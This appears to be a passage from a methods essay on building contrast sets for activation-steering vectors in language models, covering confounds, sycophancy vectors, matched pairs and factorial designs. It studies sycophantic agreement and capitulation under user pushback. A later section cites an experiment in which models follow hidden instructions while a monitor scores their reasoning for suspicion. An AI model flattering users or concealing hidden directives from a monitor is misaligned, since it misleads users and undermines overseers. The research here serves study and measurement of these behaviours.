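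Labels can also come from the model's own answers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, gave 4,000 trivia questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B and allowed them to say "I don't know". For each question they took the model's most likely answer and five random samples. If none of the six was correct, the question went into the "unknown" set. Otherwise it went into the comparison set. A question can still count as unknown when the model knows the answer. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time, for instance, all five samples will miss it with probability $0.95^5 = 0.77$.

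The models abstained on 57 to 78% of the questions, so the "unknown" set consisted mostly of abstentions (82% in Llama, 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma), and the rest were wrong answers. Sadeghi and Becker note that their vector therefore mainly separates questions the model will abstain on from questions it will answer correctly. They did not build a vector from wrong answers alone. Without the breakdown of the "unknown" set, a reader could easily assume that the vector represents missing knowledge.

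Splitting the errors also showed that the vector mainly affected uncertain ones. The researchers called a wrong answer uncertain if it appeared in at most two of the five samples and confident if it appeared in at least four. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention on uncertain errors by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The gains were only 5, 4 and 2 points on confident errors, and 7, 3 and 1 on correct answers. Random vectors, at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text as much as the steering vector did, raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7, 9 and 1 points.

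So the vector has more effect than a random one, but mostly where the answer was already unstable. If it had made the model treat every question as one it couldn't answer, the confident errors should have changed more, at least at this strength. To isolate abstention, a researcher could compare unanswerable questions that the model declines with unanswerable questions that it answers. As with refused and answered harmful requests, the two groups would still differ in whatever led the model to decline some of them.

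### Auditing the questions

These cases suggest a check that a researcher can make before computing any activations, starting with a list of properties that belong to the question alone. For most sets, these will include the source, topic, length, opening words and language, whether the question has a settled answer, whether a passage comes with it, and how the model responds without steering. Where a label needs judgement, such as topic, whoever assigns it shouldn't know which set the question came from. Wrong labels are also common enough to be worth checking for. Lavi and colleagues found that 26% of the cases their method got wrong had incorrect labels in the data set.

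The next step is to tabulate each property by set. For a property with two values, the most useful number is the difference between the two sets in how often one of the values occurs ($p - r$ in the linear model), because the unwanted component of the vector is proportional to it. A significance test is less useful because it will detect a difference too small to matter if there are enough questions, and can miss a large one if there are few.

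The tabulation has to compare the two sets being subtracted. Joad and colleagues had a language model label their prompts with 18 topics without showing it the category. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories of refusal, and technology and health in ten each, so they conclude that subject matter alone can't explain the differences between the vectors. But a topic can appear in every category and still make up 5% of one and 40% of another. They also labelled only the prompts that call for a refusal, not the benign prompts on the other side of the subtraction, so the table can't reveal a difference in topic between the two sets.

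A list covers only the properties that someone thought of. To find others, the researcher can train a classifier to predict which set a question belongs to from the text of the question alone. Logistic regression on word counts is enough to start with. The researcher has to measure the classifier's accuracy on questions it wasn't trained on, and keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split so that it can't score well by memorising them.

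The result has a simple interpretation when the two sets are the same size. Treat the classifier's guess as a property of the question. If it guesses "positive" for a share $p'$ of the positive questions and $r'$ of the negative ones, its accuracy is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + p' - r'),$$

so $p' - r' = 2A - 1$. An accuracy of 60% means that the classifier has found a property whose share differs by 20 points between the sets, like the 60/40 split that removed 40% of the effect in the worked example. A 90/10 split would show up as an accuracy of about 90%, provided that the classifier can recognise the question type.

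The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. When the classifier is guessing, its accuracy on $n$ held-out questions has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. With 64 questions, the total used for each of the refusal vectors above, that is 6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would be within the range of chance. With 1,000 questions it is 1.6 points. An accuracy near 50% also doesn't prove that the sets match, since a stronger classifier might find a difference that word counts miss.

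What a high accuracy means for a classifier that sees only the questions depends on the property the vector is meant to capture. If that property is the quality of the answer, the classifier should do no better than chance, and accuracy reliably above chance points to a confound. For a harmfulness vector, the classifier should succeed, because harmfulness is a property of the question. It should also be able to separate refused requests from answered ones, since the prompt determines the model's most likely reply and a good enough classifier could learn to predict it. In those cases, the researcher can give the classifier only properties that should be irrelevant, such as length, topic and source, and measure its accuracy. If length alone predicts whether a request is harmful 80% of the time, the researcher needs to match the harmful and harmless requests on length before subtracting their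 activations.

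## Checking whether the answers differ in more than their quality

Even when both sets contain the same questions, the answers can differ in ways unrelated to the target property. One contrast pair from an early sycophancy vector has several such differences. The user, a PhD student, writes that private firms have too much influence over research on language processing and asks whether the model agrees. The options are (A) Agree and (B) Disagree. The two texts are identical except that the positive one ends with (A) and the negative one ends with (B).

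The positive answer sides with the user, which is what the researcher wanted to capture. It also endorses a claim, is labeled A and picks the first option. These three differences cancel in the average only if enough other pairs reverse them, for example with users who reject the claim or with the options in the other order. Ordinary agreement can't cancel, because every positive answer agrees with the person asking. On a question of opinion, no correct answer can separate flattery from ordinary agreement.

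### An early sycophancy vector and two objections

The pair comes from a 2023 blog post. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* averaged 5,000 such pairs at layer 29 of Llama 2 7B, in the base version without chat training, to make a steering vector. Adding the vector made the model's answers to TruthfulQA less truthful, and subtracting it made them more truthful. Asked where fortune cookies come from, the model answered "China" with the vector added. With the vector subtracted, it answered that no one knows for sure.

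A reader suggested in the comments that the vector might have nothing to do with sycophancy. The question always comes at the end of the prompt, after the user's description of themselves, so the vector might only change how much the model uses text from before the last 10 to 20 tokens. Ignoring the description would usually lead to a better answer. The author thought this unlikely. The vector had a large positive dot product with activations that decoded to words such as "sycophancy" and "agree", and a large negative one with those that decoded to "truth" and "honesty". Adding the vector also made the model more likely to say that sounding good matters more than being correct, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

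The model's stated preference is better evidence than the list of words, because the question about its preference has no user description to ignore. The TruthfulQA questions shown in the post don't have one either, yet the vector had a larger effect on them than on a set of questions that did. The list of words is weaker because a vector for agreeing with anything would also match "agree".

Another reader asked whether subtracting the vector just made the model contrarian. They proposed asking the same question about the size of government once as a conservative and once as a liberal. A model that had stopped flattering would give the same answer both times, while a contrarian one would recommend small government to the liberal and big government to the conservative.

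### Steering that also reduces agreement with true statements

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) ran a similar test on Llama 3 8B. He wrote two opposing statements on each of 25 topics in four categories and presented each statement as the user's own view. The prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, say yes or no, and explain. He ran each prompt 20 times with random sampling. He then built a vector by subtracting the average activation on trials where the model agreed from the average on trials where it disagreed, and added it at layer 8.

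| Category | Topics | Example of the two stances | Change in agreement with each stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions with no expected preference | 6 | Cats or dogs make better pets | −92% and −75% |
| Opinions where training may favour a side | 7 | Remote or office work is better | −65% and −25% |
| Common misconceptions | 6 | People use 10% or most of their brains | −24% and −20% |
| Settled facts | 6 | The Earth is flat or round | False: stayed near zero. True: −20% |

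Testing both stances changed how Buchan classified the model's behaviour before steering. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but only 16% of the time that films are better than books, so it had a fairly stable preference. Testing only the first stance would have made it look sycophantic. On cats and dogs, it agreed with nearly all users, whichever animal they preferred. With the vector added, it became contrarian, mostly disagreeing with both sides.

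Steering also made the model less willing to state settled facts, such as that the Earth is round or that the moon landing happened. Buchan therefore interprets the vector as a general signal for disagreement. The usual evaluation would miss this side effect because it tests only false claims, which the model already rejects.

He rules out a uniform push towards disagreement, though. On the topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement started at 93% and fell by 89%. On true statements, it started at 96% and fell by only 14%.

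That conclusion may be too strong, because similar percentages can come from very different margins between the scores for "yes" and "no". If the vector reduces this margin by 5 units on every prompt, a model that says "yes" 93% of the time starts with a margin of 2.6 and falls to about 8%. One that says "yes" 99.9% of the time starts with a margin of 6.9 and falls to about 87%. These falls are close to the ones Buchan measured, and 20 trials are too few to distinguish 99.9% from 96%. Measuring the scores would show whether the vector reduces the margin equally on every prompt.

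Buchan recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, which should be the same whether the model goes on to agree or disagree. The vector therefore reflects the difference between statements that the model usually accepts and statements that it usually rejects. The first group contains most of the opinions about pets and seasons, and the second contains nearly all the false facts. So the vector may partly represent "this claim is false", or the difference between a factual claim and a matter of taste. Either could reduce agreement with true statements.

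The same issue weakens his finding that the model represents the two kinds of agreement in different parts of activation space. The examples of agreement with true facts came from only six prompts, on different topics from the rest, so topic alone could produce the separation.

The size of the side effect also depended on the prompt. At half the strength, agreement with three true statements fell from 100% to 97% under the casual prompt but to 70% under a neutral one. Each figure comes from about 30 trials. In Mistral 7B the vector barely reduced sycophancy, so Buchan couldn't run the comparison there.

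### Separate vectors for two kinds of agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, reached a different result. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, where a user's claim is either right or wrong. If the user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, the answer counts as sycophantic agreement; if the user says 6 and the model agrees, it counts as genuine agreement. Some answers also praised the user, whether or not the agreement was sycophantic. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when no one suggested an answer, so that ignorance wouldn't be counted as sycophancy.

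Each behaviour's vector came from activations at the end of the answer. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine began to fall around layer 10 and reached about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The vector for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

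A cosine near zero doesn't mean that the two vectors have nothing in common. Scale them to the same length and write one as $g - u$ and the other as $g + u$, where $g$ is the part they share and $u$ is the part that distinguishes them. These parts are at right angles, and the cosine is

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert u\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

At a cosine of 0.99, $u$ is about 7% as long as the shared part, $g$. At 0.07 it is about 93% as long, so $g$, which presumably represents agreement, is still slightly longer. The model has come to distinguish the two behaviours while still representing what they have in common.

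It also isn't clear what $u$ represents. Among answers that agree with the user, the sycophantic ones are always false and the genuine ones always true. The vector for sycophantic agreement could therefore partly be a vector for stating something false.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested the vectors by steering. In Qwen3 30B, adding the vector for sycophantic agreement raised that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while no other behaviour changed by more than 1.0 point. Subtracting the vector for genuine agreement reduced that behaviour by 8.7 points and changed the others by at most 0.4. Effects in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B were mostly smaller but also selective.

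A single agreement vector could produce these numbers, so they are weaker evidence for two separate controls than they look. Before steering, the model agreed with every correct claim in the test and almost no incorrect ones. Adding a general agreement vector would raise agreement with incorrect claims but couldn't raise it with correct ones. Subtracting the vector would lower agreement with correct claims but could hardly lower it with incorrect ones. The team added one vector and subtracted the other, so in both cases the test had little or no room to show a change in agreement with the other kind of claim.

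A test on TruthfulQA questions that include a user's suggested answer avoids most of this problem. The unsteered model agreed with a false suggestion in 49.8% of its outputs and with a true one in 6.2%. Subtracting the vector for sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with false suggestions by 4.5 points and with true ones by 0.2. Adding the vector for genuine agreement raised agreement with false suggestions by 0.9 points and with true ones by 2.9. The effects were small, even with much stronger vectors than in the first test, but each vector mainly changed the behaviour it was meant to change. This is better evidence than the first test that the two kinds of agreement can be steered separately.

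The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

- Buchan's two sets were "agreed" and "disagreed", with no label for whether the user was right. Vennemeyer and colleagues put agreement with true and false claims in different sets, so their vectors could reflect the difference.
- Buchan recorded activations before the answer, and Vennemeyer and colleagues at its end, when the text already contained the true or false statement.
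- Layer 8 may be too early. In Qwen3 30B the two kinds of agreement had hardly separated by then, and steering became selective only around layer 20. Layer numbers don't carry over directly between models, though, and Buchan also found the side effect at layer 16.
- Most of Buchan's sycophantic topics were matters of taste, while Vennemeyer and colleagues studied claims with a correct answer. They may not have measured the same behaviour.

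The first difference is probably the most important, because if two things always vary together in a contrast set, no choice of token or layer can produce a vector that separates them. Building both kinds of vector in one model, on the same prompts, would test this.

### Matching the question but not the pushback

Sycophancy also occurs when a model gives up a correct answer after a user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts this in Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They asked trivia questions, challenged each answer with one of four scripted messages, and compared cases where the model switched to a wrong answer with cases where it kept its answer. They computed these differences within each question before averaging them, because models give up their answers more easily on some questions than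 on others.

Comparing replies to the same question removes the question from the contrast but brings in the wording of the challenge. The models always chose their most likely next word, so a model could switch to a wrong answer on a question once and hold firm once only if the two challenges differed. Across all questions, "Are you sure?" made up 30% of the challenges after which Qwen switched to a wrong answer and 21% of those after which it held firm. For Llama, the challenge with the largest imbalance was an emotional appeal, also at 30% and 21%.

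The vector barely predicted whether the model gave in on questions not used to build it. Aamir and Bin Adil measured its discriminability as the probability that a case where the model gave in scores higher than one where it held firm, so 0.5 is chance. In a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen, this was 0.81 on the cases used to build the vector but 0.53 on left-out questions. With more data, the best results on left-out questions were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the prompt contained a challenge, so it could find a direction where one existed.

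They didn't steer with the vector, and larger models or other tokens might give a different result. Still, 0.81 would have looked like success. With thousands of dimensions and a few dozen examples, a difference of means can separate almost any two groups it was built from, so a confounded vector and one that captures nothing look equally convincing.

Grading errors can also put answers in the wrong set. A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars, but rejects it. Grading by searching for the correct answer's text misses such replies. The resulting estimates of how often the models gave in were too low by 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

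Other contrasts may work better for sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a standard sycophancy vector with ready-made vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge, which are built from the model's answers in those roles. According to Aamir and Bin Adil's summary, vectors for roles associated with doubt and scrutiny reduced sycophancy by 68 to 98% as much as the standard vector did, and accuracy held up when the user was right.

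The distinction also matters when a vector is used for measurement. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, built sycophancy vectors from 450 multiple-choice questions whose two answers differ only in the final letter. To find out which stage of training makes models sycophantic, they scored training data by projecting its activations onto these vectors. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from the stage where models learn from example answers. If the vectors mostly captured agreement, a high score could mean only that the assistant in those examples often says yes.

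### When success and the output label go together

The output label can also be a confound, as in a task where the model answers "entailment" or "contradiction". Zhangdie Yuan and Andreas Vlachos built a vector for this task in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* and tested how steering changed the model's answers. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was nearly perfect on the entailments but found none of the 4,957 contradictions.

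To fix this, they subtracted the average activation on 100 contradiction items that the model got wrong from the average on 100 that it got right. Both sets had the same type of question, but the correct answers all ended in "contradiction" and the wrong ones in "entailment". The correct answers also seem to have come from prompts with worked examples, which would be another difference.

Correct reasoning and the label are completely confounded in this contrast set, but a short calculation shows what the label part of the vector does to the output. At the end of the network, the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation $h$ with that token's output vector. Write $w_C$ and $w_E$ for the output vectors of "contradiction" and "entailment". Adding $\lambda s$ to $h$ changes the gap between the two scores by

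$$\lambda\, s \cdot (w_C - w_E).$$

This amount is the same for every question because it doesn't depend on $h$. If $s$ points along $w_C - w_E$, steering in effect gives the word "contradiction" a fixed bonus. This is exact only if the researcher adds the vector at the very end. Yuan and Vlachos added theirs at layer 13 of 16, so the remaining layers can still change its effect. They also didn't report the cosine between their vector and $w_C - w_E$, which would have tested the explanation directly.

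They propose a behavioural test instead, which they call cross-rule transfer:

1. Find related kinds of question that the unsteered model already answers correctly at least 95% of the time, using the same output labels.
2. Add the vector on all of these questions, without first checking whether they need it.
3. Measure the new accuracy, and count how many answers changed to the label the vector was supposed to encourage.
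4. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, count the vector as a repair. If it falls and the errors are mostly that label, count the vector as a push towards the label.

The shared labels are essential. A trivia question never calls for the word "contradiction", so a vector that makes that word more likely could leave trivia scores unchanged.

Steering reduced Llama's accuracy on 500 entailment items from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number it answered with "contradiction" rose from 2 to 298. When the researchers added the same vector only to the question types that needed "contradiction", Llama scored 100% with no side effects, so a benchmark run that way would have shown a perfect repair. A vector from principal components reduced accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%. Another vector, built from failures on MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, reduced accuracy to 35.4% on pairs that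 the model had handled well.

The most informative control applied the vector to different parts of the model's output. The model writes a short explanation before its label. Steering only while it wrote the label recovered every contradiction, and steering only during the explanation recovered none. We would expect this if the vector directly influenced the choice of label, but it is hard to explain if the vector improved the model's reasoning.

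The other controls are less informative. Adding a fixed bonus to the label's score gave the same accuracy as steering on three further tasks. But the steered model answered "contradiction" to every question in those tasks, and any method that does this gets the same accuracy. A vector from randomly shuffled success and failure labels also recovered all the contradictions, while random vectors of equal length had no effect. This suggests that the label dominates the activations, but a shuffled vector could just as easily have pointed towards "entailment". Mapping Llama's vector into Qwen3.5 9B raised accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%, which fits the idea that both models represent the labels similarly. Steering at layer 2 gained only 15 points and caused thousands of new errors.

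The main result comes from only one model, with about a billion parameters. Qwen3.5 9B got only 45.2% of the entailment items right without steering, too few for the test to apply. Its own vector pushed the opposite way, towards "entailment", and raised that score to 74.2%.

Yuan and Vlachos's choice of steering strength is another problem. They ran the test at a strength of 1.5 and state that no strength fixes the contradictions without damaging the entailments. Yet they also report 100% accuracy on the original data at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, up from 69.6% without steering. Those data must have contained both labels, since a model that always says "entailment" would have scored zero on contradictions alone. If so, a weaker vector fixed the errors without causing new ones, and accuracy fell to 40.4% because the steering was too strong.

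Even that wouldn't show that the vector improved the model's reasoning. The model may already score "contradiction" somewhat higher on the items where it is correct, but never high enough to choose it. Adding the right fixed amount to that score on every item would then correct every answer. Repeating the transfer test at each strength, on items with both labels, would show how wide the useful range of strengths is and whether the same range works on new kinds of question.

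### A checklist for the answers

Most answer-level confounds are visible in the text, so the researcher can look for them before computing any activations. For multiple-choice pairs, the first check is how often the positive answer is A. If it is A in 60% of pairs, the negative answer is A in the other 40%, a gap of 20 points between the sets. Even a 55/45 split gives a gap of 10 points. Models can also favour a letter or a position regardless of the answer's content, and letter and position vary together unless the researcher changes which letter comes first.

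Free-text answers avoid the answer letters but differ in other ways. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which builds vectors to help vision-language models handle ambiguous questions, notes that two free-text responses may differ in length, wording and vocabulary as well as in strategy. Multiple-choice pairs give a cleaner contrast, but the vector then comes from a different format than the one it will be applied to.

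Length and tone often change together. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) compares answers written with and without instructions about style. Answers written with an "engaging" instruction were longer than those without it in about 75% of comparisons, while answers written with an "efficient" instruction were longer in about 21%. The friendly and neutral answers in a contrast set are therefore likely to differ in length as well as tone.

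Shortening the long answers is risky because it can also change their style. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shortened answers to match the length of a more concise set and found that this also removed hedges, clarifying questions and lists, so the experiment could no longer separate length from style. Comparing good and poor answers that were already similar in length avoids this problem, though it may leave fewer examples. It may also remove some of the difference in quality if the better answers are longer because they explain more.

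How the researcher selects the questions can change the answer contrast even when the labels stay the same. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two vectors for correct minus wrong answers pointed in different directions when each was built from 80 question pairs selected in a different way. The contrast between two answers also grew with the gap between their probabilities under the model. It is therefore worth recording the probability the model assigns to each answer, alongside the properties below.

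| Property | What to compare between the positive and negative sets |
|---|---|
| Output label | How often each label or final word appears, separately for each correct label |
| Letter | The share of answers marked A, B and so on |
| Order | How often the chosen answer is the first option, and whether this changes when the options swap places |
| Length | The average and spread of the number of tokens, and how many answers stop at the length limit |
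| Tone | The share of answers with praise, apologies, hedges or a refusal |
| Agreement | The share of answers that side with the user, separately for users who are right and users who are wrong |

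## Designing a contrast set that separates question type from response quality

A researcher building a contrast set from scratch can design it so that question type cancels out. The first step is to decide what counts as a good answer. If the same question can have both a good and a poor answer, the researcher can use matched pairs. Otherwise, the set needs examples of all four combinations of question type and answer quality.

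### Naming the target property and the confounds

The measure of quality should be specific enough that two people who apply it separately usually agree. For a factual question, it can be whether the answer gives the right year. For the question about renting or buying, it might be whether the answer compares the costs of each and ends with a recommendation. But a set that uses both measures may not have a single quality direction, because accurate answers may not differ from wrong ones in the way thorough answers differ from superficial ones. In the linear model, this would appear as a large interaction, $m$. A researcher who wants one vector for both kinds of question should score every answer on one scale, such as how much it would help the person who asked, although raters will probably agree less about that than about a year.

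The next step is to list everything else that could differ between good and poor answers and decide how to handle each item. Some properties can stay constant, for example by using only English questions. Others, such as topic, can vary as long as both sides have the same mix. A few may be part of what the vector should capture, such as length when better answers are longer because they explain more. It's best to make these choices before seeing any steering results, because it is tempting afterwards to keep whichever version steers best.

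### Matched pairs

The simplest source of matched pairs is questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. For *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Yi-Long Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. He kept the questions with both right and wrong answers and picked one of each at random. Llama 3.1 8B gave both kinds of answer to 3,394 of 5,549 maths problems, but to only 3,682 of 17,856 questions about which actor played a film character. OLMo 3 7B gave both kinds to 1,093 of the film questions. The method therefore tends to select questions of medium difficulty, and the vector may work differently on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

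Researchers can also instruct a model to write both answers. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) generated one answer with an instruction to show a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other with an instruction to do the opposite. They then removed the instructions and recorded the activations for the question and answer alone. They had first tried asking another language model to edit an ordinary answer into two versions, but found that this worked poorly for the behaviours they were studying.

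In *AmbiSteer*, by Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, the positive answers to an ambiguous question about an image ask for clarification or cover several interpretations. An outside model, Qwen3-8B, wrote only the negative answers, each of which should commit to a single interpretation. Two of the researchers read 100 of the negative answers and found one that didn't. Riedler and colleagues warn that the vector may still reflect Qwen's wording habits, which appear only in the negative answers. Having the same model write both the positive and negative answers in the same way reduces this risk.

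A matched pair holds only the question constant. *A Universal Framework for Factorial Matched Observational Studies with General Treatment Types* (2025) describes the equivalent problem in studies that match similar people and compare their treatments. If a second treatment also varies within a matched group, the difference in outcomes may come from either treatment.

Half the pairs should come from open-ended questions and half from factual ones, so that the interaction cancels as well as question type.

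### Filling the four cells

Some questions can't supply a matched pair. A model may never get an easy factual question wrong, for example, or may never answer a difficult open-ended one well. The researcher then has to fill the four cells with different questions, ideally from the same sources in every cell, and compute the average activation of each:

| | Good answers | Poor answers |
|---|---|---|
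| Open-ended questions | $\mu_{OG}$ | $\mu_{OP}$ |
| Factual questions | $\mu_{FG}$ | $\mu_{FP}$ |

Three vectors follow from these averages:

$$\text{quality} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{OG}-\mu_{OP})+(\mu_{FG}-\mu_{FP})\big]$$

$$\text{question type} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{OG}-\mu_{FG})+(\mu_{OP}-\mu_{FP})\big]$$

$$\text{interaction} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{OG}-\mu_{OP})-(\mu_{FG}-\mu_{FP})\big]$$

The quality vector is the difference between good and poor answers within each question type, averaged over the two types. Question type is constant within each subtraction, so it cancels. The question-type vector is the difference between open-ended and factual questions at the same quality level, averaged over the two levels. The interaction vector is half the gap between the good-minus-poor differences for the two question types. In the linear model, the three vectors equal $2q$, $2t$ and $2m$.

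Suppose that $t$, $q$ and $m$ are at right angles and have lengths 3, 1 and 0.5. Leaving out the constant $c$, the cell means are:

| Cell | Along $t$ | Along $q$ | Along $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, open-ended | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Poor, open-ended | 3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Good, factual | −3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Poor, factual | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

Subtracting poor factual answers from good open-ended ones gives (6, 2, 0), which mostly reflects question type. The formula for the quality vector gives (0, 2, 0).

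The step from poor to good is (0, 2, 1) for open-ended questions and (0, 2, −1) for factual ones. The cosine between these steps is 0.6, so a separate vector for each question type might steer better than their average. With real vectors, noise also lowers the cosine. Before concluding that the quality direction differs between question types, the researcher should compare the cosine between the two types' vectors with the cosine between vectors from two halves of the same type's data, as Joad and colleagues did for refusal.

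The formulas give every cell the same weight whatever its size, but a small cell makes the result noisy. If activations vary equally in all cells, with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the quality vector has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4}\left(\frac{1}{n_{OG}}+\frac{1}{n_{OP}}+\frac{1}{n_{FG}}+\frac{1}{n_{FP}}\right).$$

With 400 examples spread evenly, this variance is $\sigma^2/100$. With cells of 180, 20, 20 and 180, it is $\sigma^2/36$, the same as for 144 examples spread evenly. Adding examples to the smallest cell therefore reduces the variance most.

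Equal cell sizes also let the researcher compute the quality vector without first deciding whether quality and question type interact. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), adding the interaction to the analysis of a balanced 2×2 trial changes neither the estimates of the two main effects nor their variances.

Adding a third factor doesn't reduce precision either, provided the total sample size stays the same. A researcher could cross answer length with question type and answer quality, put 50 examples in each of the eight cells, and estimate the quality vector as precisely as with 100 examples in each of four cells. It would be harder to find enough examples for the unusual cells, such as long, poor answers to factual questions.

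### Having independent raters check each cell

The examples in a cell may not have the properties its label describes. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) found this problem in their own 2×2 design. They gave models an expert persona and a hidden instruction, then had a monitor model score how suspicious the reasoning looked. The reasoning looked more suspicious with harmful instructions than with harmless ones. But the harmful instructions also clashed with the persona, while the harmless ones suited it, so either the harm or the clash could have caused the difference.

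The team wrote instructions for the two missing cells. A harmful instruction that suits the persona, for example, has a senior software developer store passwords as plain text because it simplifies debugging. Judges who didn't know which cell an instruction belonged to then rated its harmfulness and its fit with the persona:

| Intended cell | Rated harm | Rated fit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, suits the persona | 0.1 | 78.7 |
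| Harmless, clashes with it | 8.9 | 51.2 |
| Harmful, suits the persona | 22.7 | 58.3 |
| Harmful, clashes with it | 72.1 | 8.1 |

The harmful instructions that suited the persona were rated 22.7 for harm, much closer to the harmless cells than to the other harmful cell, which was rated 72.1. If we apply the formulas for the vectors to the ratings, going from "harmless" to "harmful" raises rated harm by 43 points on average but also lowers rated fit by 32. Going from "suits" to "clashes" lowers rated fit by 39 points but also raises rated harm by 29. Vectors built from these four cells would still mix the two properties heavily, even though no cell is empty.

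Shi and colleagues regressed suspicion on the two ratings instead of the labels. A better fit with the persona clearly lowered suspicion, while harm had no clear effect of its own. This supports the idea that a clash with the persona raises suspicion, but they don't present it as proof because the instructions that suited the persona varied too little in harm.

Raters should score a sample from every cell on the target property and each confound, without knowing which cell an example came from. Applying the quality formula to their scores should give a large difference in quality and almost none in the confounds. If it doesn't, the researcher can rewrite or replace examples before computing any activations.

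Ready-made labels need the same check. Riedler and colleagues took questions labelled ambiguous from ClearVQA, a published data set, and had a student annotator compare each one with its image. Only 995 of the 1,928 questions were ambiguous. Another 633, about a third, had a clear meaning and would have been put in the wrong cell without the check. The rest were uncertain or unusable.

### Balancing letters and splitting by question

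In multiple-choice pairs, the good answer should be option A in half the examples of each cell, not just half the examples overall. If the good answer is A in 70% of the open-ended pairs and 30% of the factual ones, the letter's effect cancels in the overall quality vector but not in a vector built from either question type alone. Including every question twice, with the options swapped, balances both letter and order and requires no new data.

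Riedler and colleagues balanced the answer letters and then checked the activations, which separated clearly by letter in the early layers. In layers 20 to 24, where the team steered, separation by letter was at chance (at most 50.2%), while separation by behaviour was at least 99.2%.

The last design decision is which questions to set aside for testing. Both answers to a question, and both versions of a pair with swapped options, must go on the same side of the split, as near-duplicates must when training the text classifier. Duplicates are easy to miss. Lu found only 17,518 distinct questions among his 17,856 film records, so he grouped identical questions before dividing the data into five parts. The researcher also needs a separate validation set for choosing the layer and steering strength, since choosing them on the test questions would inflate the result.

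### When matched pairs still follow the model's own judgement

Some confounds are invisible in the text, such as whether the model believes its own answer. Lu measured this by asking each model, after every answer, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" He kept a pair only if the model gave a probability of at least 70% to either "Yes" or "No" for both answers. This gave four cells, shown here for Qwen2.5 7B on maths:

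| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2,139 | 168 |
| Wrong answer | 1,719 | 588 |

He recorded activations at the last token of each answer, before the model received the question about it.

Qwen accepted 93% of the right answers in this set and 75% of the wrong ones, so the two sides differ by 18 points in self-judgement even though both answers in each pair are to the same question. Lu built the ordinary vector, right minus wrong, and tested it on right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it accepts. A correctness vector should score the rejected right answers higher. Lu tested each of the four models from maths to films and from films to maths, and in all eight tests the vector more often scored the accepted wrong answers higher. The probability of this, averaged over the middle and later layers, ranged from 0.57 to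 0.87.

**The within-question difference.** With $K = \pm1$ for right or wrong and $J = \pm1$ for accepted or rejected, the activation for an answer is

$$a = h + K\,k + J\,j + KJ\,m + \varepsilon,$$

where $h$ is the contribution of the question, $k$ the direction for correctness, $j$ the direction for self-judgement, and $m$ their interaction. Subtracting the wrong answer from the right one to the same question removes $h$, whatever it is:

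$$d = 2k + (J_+ - J_-)\,j + (J_+ + J_-)\,m + \text{noise}.$$

$J_+$ is the model's judgement of the right answer and $J_-$ its judgement of the wrong one. There are four possible kinds of pair:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | $2k + 2m$ |
| Accepted | Rejected | $2k + 2j$ |
| Rejected | Accepted | $2k - 2j$ |
| Rejected | Rejected | $2k - 2m$ |

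If the model always accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one, the data contain only $2k + 2j$, so $k$ and $j$ are completely confounded. Any three of the four kinds of pair give three independent equations for the three unknown vectors, and least squares can then estimate all of them. In the rank check, each pair contributes a row with the coefficients $2$, $J_+ - J_-$ and $J_+ + J_-$, and the matrix of these rows must have rank three.

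All eight of Lu's data sets passed, which means only that an estimate exists for each. Three of the four kinds of pair were enough for OLMo 3 on film questions, which had no pairs with a rejected right answer and an accepted wrong one. OLMo's maths set had only seven such pairs, so it provided little direct evidence about them.

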